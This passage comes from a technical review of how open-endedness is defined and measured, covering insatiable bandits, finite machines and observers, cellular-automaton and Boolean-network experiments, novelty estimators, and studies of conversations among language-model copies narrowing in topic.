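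Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, observed that Thompson sampling can do badly when the best action takes far more information to find than a nearly best one, and proposed learning the nearly best one instead. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) describes agents that choose such targets themselves and revise them as they learn. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, tested the approach on guessing the first two digits of π. Thompson sampling, which tried whole pairs, needed up to 90 guesses, while an agent that aimed for one digit and then the other needed at most 20.

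In the insatiable bandit, by contrast, the designer writes the schedule of targets in advance. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that this may make the method fragile in practice.

### When reward and knowledge come apart

Open-endedness does not require unlimited rewards like those in the insatiable linear bandit. In a variant, the insatiable logistic bandit, a formula converts the sum of the values into a reward between 0 and 1. Getting closer to 1 still requires more knowledge. For example, the proven minimum knowledge is 4.6 nats higher for an expected reward of 0.999 than for one of 0.99. In a version without noise, an agent can try one new switch at each step and keep the good ones. The gap between its reward and the maximum then shrinks exponentially, so the knowledge its reward requires grows in proportion to time, and the variant is open-ended.

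However, the agent's improvement soon becomes imperceptible. By Zhu and Van Roy's formula, its expected reward is within a trillionth of a trillionth of the maximum after 1,000 steps. Sigaud and colleagues' robot has the same weakness, because its target speeds approach its top speed forever. A definition meant to exclude novelty without improvement therefore accepts an agent whose further improvement nobody could measure.

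The opposite problem arises in an environment from *Exploration Unbound*, which Arumugam and colleagues introduce with a student who guesses the digits of π. A teacher rewards a correct string of opening digits and penalizes a wrong one, by amounts that grow with the string's length. If the rewards had an upper limit, the student could eventually do best by repeating the digits already known. In the formal version, an unknown sequence of whole numbers replaces π and the rewards have no limit. Arumugam and colleagues prove that an agent cannot be optimal if it stops exploring or if it always explores.

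Every reward in this example has a bit-equivalent of zero, even though the example seems a clear case of endless useful learning. Suppose each correct number doubles the reward and carries about 3.2 bits of information. Knowing ten numbers then earns 1,024 and takes about 32 bits. But the definition covers every way of choosing an action, including lotteries. Suppose a lottery gives the correct string of 40 numbers with probability one in a billion, and otherwise the empty string, which earns 1. The 40 numbers earn about a trillion, so the expected reward is about 1,100, while the mutual information is at most about a ten-millionth of a bit. Longer strings with smaller probabilities bring the mutual information as close to zero as you like at the same expected reward.

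The environment is therefore not open-ended under Zhu and Van Roy's definition. This is because the definition uses average reward, which a tiny chance of an enormous prize can dominate. Measuring how much information an agent needs to reach a given reward in most runs might avoid this problem. The insatiable linear bandit doesn't have it, because each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information, even for a lottery.

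### Reward in place of an observer

Despite these problems, the bit-equivalent gives a rate, which the observer-based definitions do not. Researchers can use it to distinguish an environment where useful knowledge grows in proportion to time from one where it grows logarithmically. The bit-equivalent also counts only knowledge that helps an agent earn reward, so the delivery robot's dances would not count if its reward depended only on the parcels.

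Zhu and Van Roy's definition has a much narrower scope because it covers only bandits, in which an action has no effect on later choices. In chess, a move changes the position, and in evolution, a new species changes the world in which others evolve. The next step they name is to extend the definition to environments like these and to those that change by themselves. For now, it cannot be applied to evolution or to a research lab.

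Someone must also supply the reward, which in this respect plays the role of an observer. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, the observer's interests determine the choice of a measure of prediction error, while in a bandit problem they determine the choice of reward. If the delivery robot's customers paid for dancing, its dances might count as improving its performance.

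The probabilities assigned to θ are a second judgment, and they represent what the agent's designer does not know. If the designer already knew the value of every switch, there would be no uncertainty about θ. Every bit-equivalent would then be zero, and the insatiable bandit would not be open-ended, just as the aircraft designs are not open-ended for an alien who already understands them. Reward and prior beliefs together therefore play much the same role as an observer, but nobody has to judge actions one at a time. The bit-equivalent cannot be determined from a single run, because it depends on averages over all the values θ might have.

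Other researchers object that improvement alone does not make a system open-ended. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that a system can keep improving its predictions within a fixed language without becoming able to construct a new one. *Beyond Fixed Representations* calls intelligence closed-ended if its task, vocabulary, objective and means of checking success are all fixed in advance. The insatiable linear bandit is closed-ended by this standard, since the switches and the rule for adding up their values never change. An agent that invented its own objectives would escape this criticism, but there might then be no single reward scale for comparing its early and late behaviour, and so no bit-equivalent to measure.

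## Finite machines, finite observers and finite records

The insatiable linear bandit has an endless row of switches, which nobody could build. Real machines have limited memory, and so do the observers who judge what they produce. Nobody can watch a process forever, so any test of open-endedness has to rely on a finite record.

### Why a closed machine repeats itself

A deterministic machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has 2ⁿ possible states, and each state determines the next. The machine must therefore return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, and from then on it repeats itself. The longest time such a machine can run before repeating itself is its recurrence time. If it produces at most one token in each state, it can produce at most 2ⁿ distinct tokens, so it is not open-ended for any observer who satisfies the difference premise.

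A car's six-digit mileage counter works this way and returns to zero after a million miles. A 64-bit counter that goes up a billion times a second returns to zero after about 585 years, and a 128-bit counter after about 10²² years. Endless counting needs unlimited memory, but the memory can grow very slowly, because each extra bit doubles the time before the counter returns to zero.

Most finite machines repeat a state long before they run out of new ones. Suppose a designer picks the next state at random for each of the 2⁶⁴ states of a 64-bit machine. At a billion steps a second, the first repeat comes after about five seconds on average. Each step can land on any earlier state, so the chance of a repeat grows with every step, just as the chance of a shared birthday grows with each person added to a group.

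The argument does not apply to a machine that can flip a coin. Suppose the machine writes the letter "a" after each head and ends the text at the first tail. It needs hardly any memory, because it outputs each letter as it goes, and a text can be any length. If it writes texts forever, it will almost certainly produce infinitely many different ones. New texts soon become rare, though, because only about one text in a billion has 30 letters or more.

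Language models usually choose their word pieces partly at random, so the recurrence time does not limit them either. A limit on length does. If a model has 100,000 word pieces and writes texts of exactly 1,000, it has at most

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

possible outputs. The model is therefore not open-ended in the strict sense, but the limit never matters in practice. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe wrote a billion texts a second for ten billion years, they would produce fewer than 10¹⁰⁷. Most of the possible texts are gibberish, but even if only ten word pieces made sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts would remain.

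*Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) lists five requirements. One is only that a system allow a "practically unlimited diversity" of individuals and interactions, which a language model's texts easily meet. Others are that mutations often lead from one viable individual to another, and that something keeps driving the population to change. A huge number of possible tokens doesn't help a process that has stopped reaching new ones, and Taylor notes that most artificial-life systems settle down rather quickly.

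### Outlasting the recurrence time

An organism's surroundings keep affecting it, so it is not a closed machine. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) tests whether a small system can go longer without repeating itself if something changes its rules as it runs.

Their systems are elementary cellular automata. Each is a ring of cells that hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under a fixed rule, a ring of w cells must repeat an earlier state within 2ʷ steps.

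Adams and colleagues call one row the organism and define two properties.

- Its evolution is unbounded if its sequence of states, or of rules, runs for longer than 2ʷ steps without repeating.
- It is innovative if no single fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states from any starting point.

They count an organism as open-ended if it has both properties. Innovation was common, appearing in more than 99% of runs for two of the three kinds of automaton they tested. In practice, then, whether an organism counts as open-ended depends almost entirely on the length of the run.

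The three kinds differ in what changes the organism's rule. In the self-dependent kind, the change depends on the organism's state and present rule, and on the state of a second row, the environment, which keeps a fixed rule. At each step, the program reverses the rule's result for every three-cell pattern in the organism that is at least as frequent there as in the environment. In the environment-driven kind, the environment always has eight cells, and the program reads them as the organism's next rule. In the random kind, each of the rule's eight results has a 50% chance of being reversed at every step.

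The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended in this sense. For the self-dependent kind, the environment is as wide as the organism.

| Width of organism | Limit under a fixed rule | Self-dependent | Environment-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 8 steps | 0.02% | 42.47% | 7.42% |
| 4 cells | 16 steps | 0.38% | 11.54% | 1.05% |
| 5 cells | 32 steps | 3.41% | 10.43% | 2.76% |
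| 6 cells | 64 steps | 0.03% | 0.27% | 0.0052% |
| 7 cells | 128 steps | 1.06% | 0.70% | 0.00047% |

The environment-driven automata do best at small widths because an eight-cell environment, with 256 possible states, drives an organism that only has to last for more than 8 steps. Each extra cell in the organism doubles the number of steps it has to exceed, while the environment stays the same size. Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs of this kind at a width of eight.

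The random automata all ended up switching at random between all zeros and all ones. Once all the cells have the same value, their neighborhoods are identical, so any rule gives them all the same new value. The researchers treated the time to reach this condition as the recurrence time.

They prefer the self-dependent kind because a designer can attach a larger environment without changing how the organism works. With an environment two and a half times as wide as the organism, 28.14% of runs were open-ended at a width of three and 5.34% at a width of seven. They conclude that only this mechanism is scalable. The evidence shows that a larger environment helps, but it supports their conclusion only weakly, since it covers just five widths and the percentages for equal widths go up and down.

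"Unbounded" is also misleading for these runs, because a self-dependent organism and its environment together form a closed deterministic machine. If both have seven cells, their state takes up 14 bits and the organism's changing rule another 8, so the pair must repeat itself within 2²², or about 4.2 million, steps. The extra memory that the environment provides only postpones the repetition.

In large systems, the first repeat takes too long to observe. Adams and colleagues suggest counting how often the organism changes its rule instead, because this count rose almost in proportion to the recurrence time. Part of that rise is expected, since a longer run gives the rule more opportunities to change. A more informative test would be whether the rate of change in a short stretch predicts the recurrence time.

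### New sequences of old states

A three-cell organism has eight states, so it can produce at most eight novelty events for an exact-match observer who counts states as tokens, however its rule changes. The novelty in these experiments is in the order of the states. Under a fixed rule, the same state always leads to the same next state. If the rule changes, state A may lead to B on one occasion and to C on another.

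An observer could therefore count sequences of states as tokens. Eight states can form 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) sequences of length ten. A deterministic pair of organism and environment cannot produce all of them in one run, because the joint state at the start of each sequence determines the rest. If both have three cells, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 joint states, so the run contains at most that many different sequences of any given length. If the observer counted the organism's entire history as the token, every step would produce a new one, but only trivially, as it would if the token included the date.

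In *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata*, Adams (2021) let two three-cell automata both change their rules. No automaton whose rule depended only on the other's state was open-ended, which Adams considers consistent with the earlier results. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier table, where the environment-driven kind has the highest percentages at widths of three to six. The environment in the earlier experiments had eight cells instead of three, which may explain the difference. Automata did outlast the limit when the states their rules depended on were chosen at random at each step, but the recurrence argument doesn't apply to random systems.

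*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* reports experiments on larger systems. In a Boolean network, each node is either on or off, and a rule sets its next value from the values of a few other nodes. The researchers varied the average number of inputs per node, generated 1,000 random networks of 100 nodes for each average, and ran each network for a million steps. Their score, Ω, is high when a network visits several different cycles and stays in each for a while. It is zero when the network settles into a single cycle or never returns to an earlier state, so a counter, which never repeats a number, would score zero.

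The ordinary deterministic networks scored close to zero. When all nodes updated together and had few inputs, networks that occasionally switched from one set of rules to another did best. With many inputs, networks whose rules allowed or blocked a change depending on the context did best. Networks whose rules mutated at random each time a node used them did poorly. The networks that switched between sets of rules also scored about zero when their nodes were wired unevenly and updated in random groups, so changing the rules is not enough by itself for a high score.

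None of these networks could have run out of states. A network of 100 nodes has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, and a run of a million steps reaches at most one in 10²⁴ of them. The deterministic networks scored badly because they settled down, which is the difficulty Taylor describes in artificial life. The paper also acknowledges that a network with fixed nodes cannot represent a change in which variables matter.

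*A Matter of Time*, a later paper by two of the same researchers, makes such changes central. It describes open-endedness as the capacity to rebuild one's own space of future possibilities instead of moving within a fixed one. A program on a computer with fixed memory can introduce new variables, but it has to store them in the same n bits, which still have only 2ⁿ states. The new variables may help it reach states it would otherwise have missed. An organism can take in matter from outside, and a program can do something similar if it can write to new storage.

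*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* applies a different limit, on information. A deterministic program, its starting state and the number of steps T are enough to reproduce the program's entire history. The history therefore contains little more information than those three things, and T takes only about log₂ T bits to write down, or 20 bits for a million steps. The paper argues that connecting finitely many finite agents does not remove this limit, and calls for lasting external memory. Two connected machines of n bits are indeed one machine of 2n bits. But the limit still allows endless novelty, since a counter with unlimited memory produces infinitely many distinct numbers even though a single sentence describes its whole history.

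### What an observer with limited memory can recognise

Suppose an observer has m internal states. Its current state and the token it sees determine both its verdict on that token and its next state. If the observer is never mistaken on any sequence of tokens, it can announce novelty at most m times.

To see why, suppose the observer is in state 7 on Monday and calls a rye loaf new, then is in state 7 again on Friday and calls a seeded roll new. If the bakery had produced another rye loaf on Friday, the observer would have wrongly called it new, because it would have been in the same state and seen the same kind of loaf as on Monday. An observer that is never wrong must therefore be in a different state at every novelty event, so with m states it can have at most m novelty events.

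Extending the argument slightly lowers the limit to m − 1. After m novelty events, the observer would have called a token new in every one of its states. Whichever state it was in next, it would again call the token from that state new if that token returned. Some observers reach this limit. For example, an observer that calls a number new only if it is higher than any before can use its m states to store the highest number so far, from 0 to m − 1. Watching a counter, it announces novelty m − 1 times and then never again.

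The proof requires only the difference premise, which is that the observer never calls an old token new. The observer may still fail to notice some new tokens. So no process is open-ended for an observer who has finite memory and satisfies the difference premise on every possible sequence, even if the process has unlimited memory and never repeats itself.

An observer with b bits of memory has 2ᵇ states, so this limit is generous. An exact-match observer needs far more memory. If there are k possible tokens, it needs a different state for every set of tokens it may have seen. If two sets led to the same state, it would give the same verdict on a token that belongs to only one of them. There are 2ᵏ sets, so it needs k bits, one for each possible token. For example, it needs 1,024 states to judge ten kinds of bread without error.

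An observer that stores only the texts it has seen needs less storage. A text of 1,000 word pieces, from a vocabulary of 100,000, takes up about 2.1 kilobytes, so a one-terabyte disk can hold about 480 million such texts. If the observer instead stores a 32-byte fingerprint of each text, a short code calculated from the text, the disk can hold about 31 billion. Two different texts may occasionally share a fingerprint, and the observer will then call a new text old. It will never call an old text new, so it still satisfies the difference premise. When the disk is full, the observer must either stop announcing novelty or delete old entries, and deleting them risks breaking the premise.

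An observer that only has to be right about one particular process may need no memory. For example, an observer with a single state, which labels every token new, is always right about a counter, though it would be wrong at the second step of the sequence 1, 1, 1. An observer that remembers only the latest token is always right about a counter that outputs each number twice, and about any other process that never returns to a token after leaving it.

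Such an observer depends on a guarantee about the process, and nobody can use the observer to check that guarantee. If the counter went back to 1, the single-state observer would still classify the output as new. Anyone who relies on this observer must already know that no number comes back, for instance from the counter's design.

### Why no record settles the question

Suppose a bakery has produced 300 breads so far, 40 of them new to its oldest customer. From now on, it may repeat its last loaf forever or keep inventing breads that the customer would call new. The record up to today is the same either way, so whatever it contains, it neither proves nor refutes that there will always be a later novelty event.

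Simpler claims are easier to test. A new bread tomorrow would prove "There will be another new bread" and refute "There will never be another new bread", but no number of days without one would refute the first claim or prove the second. "There will always be another new bread" can't be proved by any record, because it requires endlessly many new breads, and it can't be refuted either, because another could still appear after any wait.

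Knowing how a process works can settle whether it is open-ended, even when a finite record of its outputs cannot. A program that lists the prime numbers in order is open-ended for the exact-match observer, because Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. But no method works for all programs, as the earlier example of the counter that runs another program showed. For programs that produce one token at each step, such a method would have to decide whether the set of outputs is infinite, which is harder than the halting problem, Turing's question of whether a program ever finishes.

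Suppose we had an oracle that could always tell whether a program finishes. We could write a program that runs the process and stops at the 101st distinct token, and ask the oracle whether it finishes. If it doesn't, the process is not open-ended. If it does, we have to ask about the 102nd token, then the 103rd, and so on. We would eventually identify every process that stops producing new tokens, but we would never finish confirming one that doesn't. By a standard theorem of computability theory, no other way of using the oracle can decide every case either.

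Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, study a related property. They call a computable system open-ended if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. One common measure of a state's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For this and similar measures, they prove that a system is open-ended exactly when it produces infinitely many different states. Only finitely many programs exist up to any given length, so infinitely many states must include some that need arbitrarily long programs. Conversely, if a system produces only finitely many states, their complexity has a maximum that no later state can exceed.

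A program that lists every string of zeros and ones passes this test, so Hernández-Orozco and colleagues add two requirements. Complexity must not fall too far along the way, and the measure must assign low complexity to random strings. One of their measures, sophistication, splits a string's description into a program that captures its structure and an input that contains the rest, and counts only the program's length. A random string has almost no structure, so its sophistication is low.

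They then consider a system that adapts repeatedly to a changing environment. If it meets both requirements, no program can calculate the times at which it is adapted, and any algorithm can find only finitely many of them. If a program could list the times, that program and the number i would be enough to describe the i-th adapted state. For infinitely many i, the number i is random and adds almost no structure, so the sophistication of those states would remain low. This contradicts the requirement that complexity not fall too far.

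The 2025 paper on Boolean networks takes this as a proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability, but the proof covers only the stronger property. A plain counter is open-ended for the exact-match observer, and its behavior is easy to calculate. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also give no example of a computable system with the stronger property. Their example, which they adapt from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, would need a solution to the halting problem to run.

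### Extrapolating a novelty curve

To apply the growing-curve test that Sigaud and colleagues propose for learning agents, someone has to extrapolate from a finite record to judge whether the total will level off or keep growing.

Two such curves can look almost the same for a long time. Suppose that after t days one robot has found 1,000 × ln(1 + t/1,000) goals, where ln is the natural logarithm, and another has found 2,000t/(2,000 + t). The first total grows without limit, but the second never reaches 2,000.

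| Day | Logarithmic curve | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 200 | 182 | 182 |
| 500 | 405 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 667 |
| 10,000 | 2,398 | 1,667 |
| 100,000 | 4,615 | 1,961 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,909 | 1,996 |

On day 500, the totals differ by 5. If discoveries are random and independent, a total of about 400 typically varies by about 20 between runs, so nobody could tell from a single run which curve a robot is following. By day 10,000, more than 27 years after the start, the difference is obvious. But a levelling curve with a higher ceiling could still match the logarithmic one closely up to that day. Extrapolation always requires an assumption about how the process will continue, even when a curve fits the past data well.

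Statisticians have a more modest tool for a nearer question, the chance that the next token is new. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is

(number of different tokens seen exactly once) / (total number of tokens seen).

If a robot has made 1,000 attempts at goals, and 60 goals came up exactly once, the estimate is 60/1,000, or 6%. This is because, if the record is shuffled at random, each attempt is equally likely to come last. The last attempt is at a new goal exactly when that goal appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 60 attempts.

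The estimate assumes that the order of the tokens carries no information, as when someone draws them independently with fixed probabilities. Evolution and learning violate this assumption, because what they produce now changes what they can produce next. Even if the assumption holds, a high estimate is weak evidence of novelty in the distant future. Suppose a process draws from a million equally likely tokens. After 1,000 draws, almost every token seen has appeared only once, and the estimate is about 99.9%. That estimate is correct for the next draw, but the process can have at most a million novelty events.

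Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many new species another season of trapping would reveal. Their formulas use the numbers of species caught once, twice, three times and so on. Without further assumptions, ecologists can use these formulas to make predictions for a period about as long as the existing record, or somewhat longer, but not indefinitely.

Sigaud and colleagues also describe a practical test by Cartoni and Baldassarre. An agent first explores an environment for a long time without external goals or rewards, and the researchers then measure how much it has learned by testing it on tasks drawn at random from the same environment. As Sigaud and colleagues point out, the test does not evaluate open-endedness itself, since an agent could do well on every task and have nothing left to learn.

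### Open-endedness up to a horizon

Another reply is to require novelty only for a finite time. Sigaud and colleagues concede that a finite set of goals may seem open-ended to an agent with a finite lifespan. Hughes and colleagues make this idea explicit in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system finitely open-ended for an observer with time horizon τ if it is novel and learnable to that observer at all times before τ, and infinitely open-ended if this is true for every τ.

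Their example is AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The world has 25 billion task variants, and the training program favours the ones the agent can learn most from. To a human observer, AdA keeps acquiring surprising new abilities, but the novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits in the variety of the tasks and in the size of the agent's neural network, and give AdA a horizon of about one month. The number of task variants is a poor guide to this horizon, since billions of tasks may require much the same abilities.

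The observer's limits can also set the horizon. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading harder and harder Wikipedia articles, which stop being learnable once the reader reaches the limits of human memory. The same series could remain open-ended for longer to a system with more memory.

Their finite definition needs repair for processes with numbered steps. The novelty clause requires every token to have a less predictable one after it, but no token follows the last one within the horizon. So no such process is finitely open-ended if the definition is taken literally. The original definition by Sigaud and colleagues would fail in the same way at the last novelty event before the horizon.

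A limit on the waits avoids this problem. Suppose someone claims that a process will produce at least one novelty event in every block of 1,000 steps until step 1,000,000. A record of those million steps shows whether the claim is true. If the claim has no final step, a single block without novelty still refutes it, but no record can prove it. However, such a claim excludes processes whose waits grow without limit, such as a bakery that takes ten times as long over each new bread as over the one before.

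The theorem also still holds in its finite form, in which k novelty events require at least k distinct tokens. If the claim about the million steps is true, there were at least 1,000 novelty events, so an observer that satisfies the difference premise has seen at least 1,000 distinct tokens. If the observer would also satisfy the premise on every other sequence, it must have at least 1,001 internal states, which takes only 10 bits of memory. None of this guarantees another novelty event after step 1,000,000.

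## Computer experiments with automated observers

A person can't examine every token in a run of six billion instructions, but a program can, and other researchers can rerun it on the same record to check its results. Researchers have built such automated observers for simulated evolution since the 1990s, and more recently for groups of language models. The observers often produce different results because they differ in which tokens they count as the same.

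### How earlier programs recognised novelty

Many mutations in Tierra change an organism's code without changing what it does. An observer that checks for exact matches in the code would classify every such mutant as new. Standish instead compared behaviour, using a program that set organisms from one run against each other in pairs. Grouping those that behaved alike in these contests left 26 kinds of organism.

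Seventeen of the kinds appeared within the first 402 million instructions. None appeared during the next two billion, and then nine more did, the last after about 5.1 billion. Anyone who had stopped the run after two billion instructions would have seen a novelty curve that had gone flat.

The later kinds of organism were no more complex than the early ones by Standish's measure, which excludes code that doesn't affect behaviour. The most complex kind, an 80-instruction organism from the start of the run, had a complexity of about 70 instructions. The longest had 397 instructions but a complexity of only about 34. An observer looking for new kinds therefore still found novelty late in the run, but one looking for record complexity would have found none after the start.

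Another drawback of counting every new mutant is that most soon die out. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed evolutionary activity statistics to count only novelties that last. Each trait has a counter that goes up for as long as the trait persists. Because a trait can also persist by luck, researchers run a neutral control, a copy of the simulation in which survival does not depend on the traits. If no counter in the control passes 500, a trait in the real simulation counts as new activity when its counter reaches 501. According to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), the full test combines this new activity with the current diversity of traits and with a measure of accumulated activity.

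This observer violates the difference premise, because it calls a trait new only after the trait has appeared hundreds of times. But each trait's counter passes 500 only once, so the observer satisfies the weaker premise that it calls each token new only finitely often, and so endless new activity would still require infinitely many distinct traits.

In 1997, Bedau, Packard and colleagues found that accumulated activity rose over time in the fossil record but not in two artificial systems. Some later systems did better. For example, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report that new activity stayed positive in several versions of Genelife, a form of Conway's Game of Life in which each live cell carries a genome that sets its local rules. A neutral control makes luck an unlikely explanation for such results,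 but it can't show that the new traits would interest anyone, a limitation that people who watched Geb had already noticed.

Rui Wang and colleagues used a different standard for novelty in *Enhanced POET* (2020), an improved version of the program that generates environments and trains agents to solve them. Their program ranks all its agents by how well they would do in each proposed environment. Suppose agent A does better than agent B both on flat ground and on gentle hills, but B does better among tree stumps. The stumps are then new by this standard because they change the ranking, while the hills leave it unchanged. The researchers counted only environments that were neither too easy nor too hard at first and that an agent later solved. The count levelled off for the original POET, which could produce only a few kinds of obstacle. It was still rising at the end of the runs for the improved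 version, which could produce a much wider range of landscapes.

Embeddings let a program compare tokens without agents. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) turns each image of a running simulation into an embedding and finds the most similar earlier image. A run scores higher when its images are, on average, less like their closest earlier matches. Among 262,144 rules in the same family as Conway's Game of Life, Conway's rule ranked in the top 5%. Since the score covers a limited number of images, it can identify varied runs but can't show that the variety would continue.

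In *Cultural Alien Sampler*, Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025) used a similar score in a program that makes pictures by combining concepts such as "anime" and "rabbit". They compared four ways of choosing new concepts over 200 generations and recorded when each run first reached 95% of its greatest distance from its starting point. On average, this took about 25 generations when the language model GPT-4o could choose any concept, 40 when it chose from a list, 100 with their own method and 130 with random choices.

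These figures are weak evidence of when novelty ended. Every finite run has a greatest distance, so there is always a generation when it first reaches 95% of that distance, even if it keeps producing new pictures until the end. The distance also has little room to grow. If embeddings have length 1, those of unrelated texts are typically about 1.41 apart, and the researchers' method reached 1.33. A run at that distance can still move on to other unrelated subjects without getting much further from its start. The rate at which runs returned close to somewhere they had already been is better evidence. It was 95% of generations when GPT-4o chose freely, compared with 45% for the researchers' method.

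### One conversation, two verdicts

The same difficulty arises in a much larger experiment, in which two automated observers would disagree about a single process. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model talk to each other without a topic. They told each copy that it existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could take any action it wanted. In each round, the copies spoke in random order and received the recent conversation and selected passages from earlier rounds, but no outside information.

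The main experiment used five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model had three runs of 1,000 rounds, for 15 runs in all.

One measure was vocabulary, the number of different words in the conversation so far. It grew throughout, and in the last 200 rounds the models still introduced about 7 new words per 1,000. Drawing words at random would also produce some new words, because rare ones eventually turn up. Kong and colleagues calculated that random draws with the same word frequencies would have produced about 3.5 new words per 1,000 at that stage.

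To measure changes in meaning, they divided each run into 100 stretches of ten rounds and used an OpenAI model to turn each stretch into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. They calculated the cosine distance between each embedding and the first, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The distance averaged 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, with no clear upward trend.

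An observer that calls a stretch new if it contains a previously unseen word would still find novelty near round 1,000. Another observer might call a stretch new only if it lies clearly further from the start than any earlier stretch, and would find little or no novelty in the second half of a typical run.

However, a conversation can keep producing new meanings while staying at a constant distance from its start, just as a person can keep discovering new streets without going more than a mile from home. In embeddings with 3,072 numbers, more than 3,000 stretches can all lie 0.192 from the first stretch and about 0.35 from one another. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that distance from the start can't establish a collapse by itself, so they added measures that don't depend on the starting point.

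| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| New words per 1,000 words | 47 | 7 |
| Effective number of topics in a stretch | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Effective number of different passages in a sample of ten | 7.2 | 7.0 |

A program finds the topics by grouping words that tend to occur together, without using embeddings. The effective number gives more weight to topics that take up more space, so it is close to 1 when a stretch of text is almost entirely about one thing. The last row applies the same idea to embeddings of ten short passages, and its value would be 1 if they all had the same meaning.

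The number of topics fell by almost a third, and the result held for all 60 combinations of settings the researchers tried. The variety of passages fell by only about 3%. The mix of topics also changed over a third less from one stretch to the next. These results are good evidence that the conversations became narrower and slower to change. They are weaker evidence that nothing new was left to find, since a conversation with fewer topics at a time can still move on to new ones.

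### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change to the set-up. They allowed longer replies, removed the long-term memory, told the models not to repeat themselves, gave them the personalities of famous scholars, mixed different models in one conversation, and inserted random disturbances every 30 rounds. They also varied the number of copies from one to ten. A single copy talking to itself levelled off too, so the copies' influence on each other can't be the only cause. None of the 13 changes reliably broadened the range of coherent meanings.

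The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word piece. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini's vocabulary grew 21-fold, and its distance fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

At a temperature of 2, much of the text was gibberish. Gibberish is endlessly new to an observer of words, because it is full of strings that have never appeared before, but very little of it is new to an observer of meaning, because one page of gibberish means much the same as another. Standish had made this point about random strings of code, which a person would group together as nonsense.

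Within a run, though, a conversation's meaning generally moved furthest from its start at intermediate temperatures, so more randomness does not always narrow the meaning. Kong and colleagues suggest that a conversation needs some randomness to change direction and enough coherence to develop a new idea.

They also trained one model, Qwen-7B, by rewarding it for moving away from what it had recently said, from its opening rounds and from what the other copies were saying. The three runs ended up further apart only because each repeated different nonsense. The result also depended on the point of comparison. Measured from the first ten rounds, the trained model's distance was about 0.40 greater than the untrained model's. Measured from the second ten rounds, the difference was only 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. The training had produced one large jump near the start, with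 no clear sign of further exploration.

Most of the changes were tested in only three runs of 200 rounds for each model. Experiments this small can easily miss a modest improvement, so some of the changes may have helped a little, though none clearly solved the problem. Mixing models may have failed because different models give similar answers, and so add less variety than expected. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between 2023 and 2026, and found that models from different companies gave increasingly similar answers over that period when asked for unusual uses of everyday objects.

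### The comparison with Reddit

To find out whether human conversations also stay close to where they start, Kong and colleagues took six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They gave the same questions to groups of three copies of one model, using four models in all, and compared 20,000 tokens (word pieces) of each conversation with the same amount of the human discussion. The average distance from the opening passage was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for the models, and people ranged more widely on all six questions.

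These distances come from passages of only 200 word pieces, so they are not comparable with the 0.192 from the main experiment. Within each part of a thread, people's passages also varied more than the models' did, averaging 0.56 versus 0.25 on a scale where 1 means that all the passages are completely different.

Part of the gap may come from how Reddit threads are structured. A thread has many more contributors than a group of three model copies, and the researchers ordered its comments by time, which mixes several side conversations. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the gap in distance from 0.140 to 0.126, but this adjustment is rough because it is based on only six questions. People also bring in news and memories from outside the thread, while the models had only the question and their own conversation. The comparison shows that Reddit threads cover a wider range in the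 same amount of text, but not that they would keep doing so indefinitely.

### What a closed conversation can show

The runs provide good evidence about a closed conversation without a task, but a system that runs experiments, reads new papers or talks to customers keeps receiving information that its models did not produce. Kong and colleagues say that they did not test whether groups of models can make scientific discoveries, and that other methods or future models may avoid the narrowing. Like any finite record, the 1,000 rounds also don't settle what would happen in a longer run, such as one of 100,000.

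Some evidence about open systems comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) compared 53 agents and interviewed some of the people who run them. Those whose agents produced more novel posts tended to value novelty for its own sake. One user with a less novel agent "didn't really care too much" about what it posted, as long as other agents approved of the posts and nobody flagged them as spam. This fits the idea that people can keep an agent's output varied by intervening, although people who care about novelty may also choose different models or instructions at the outset.

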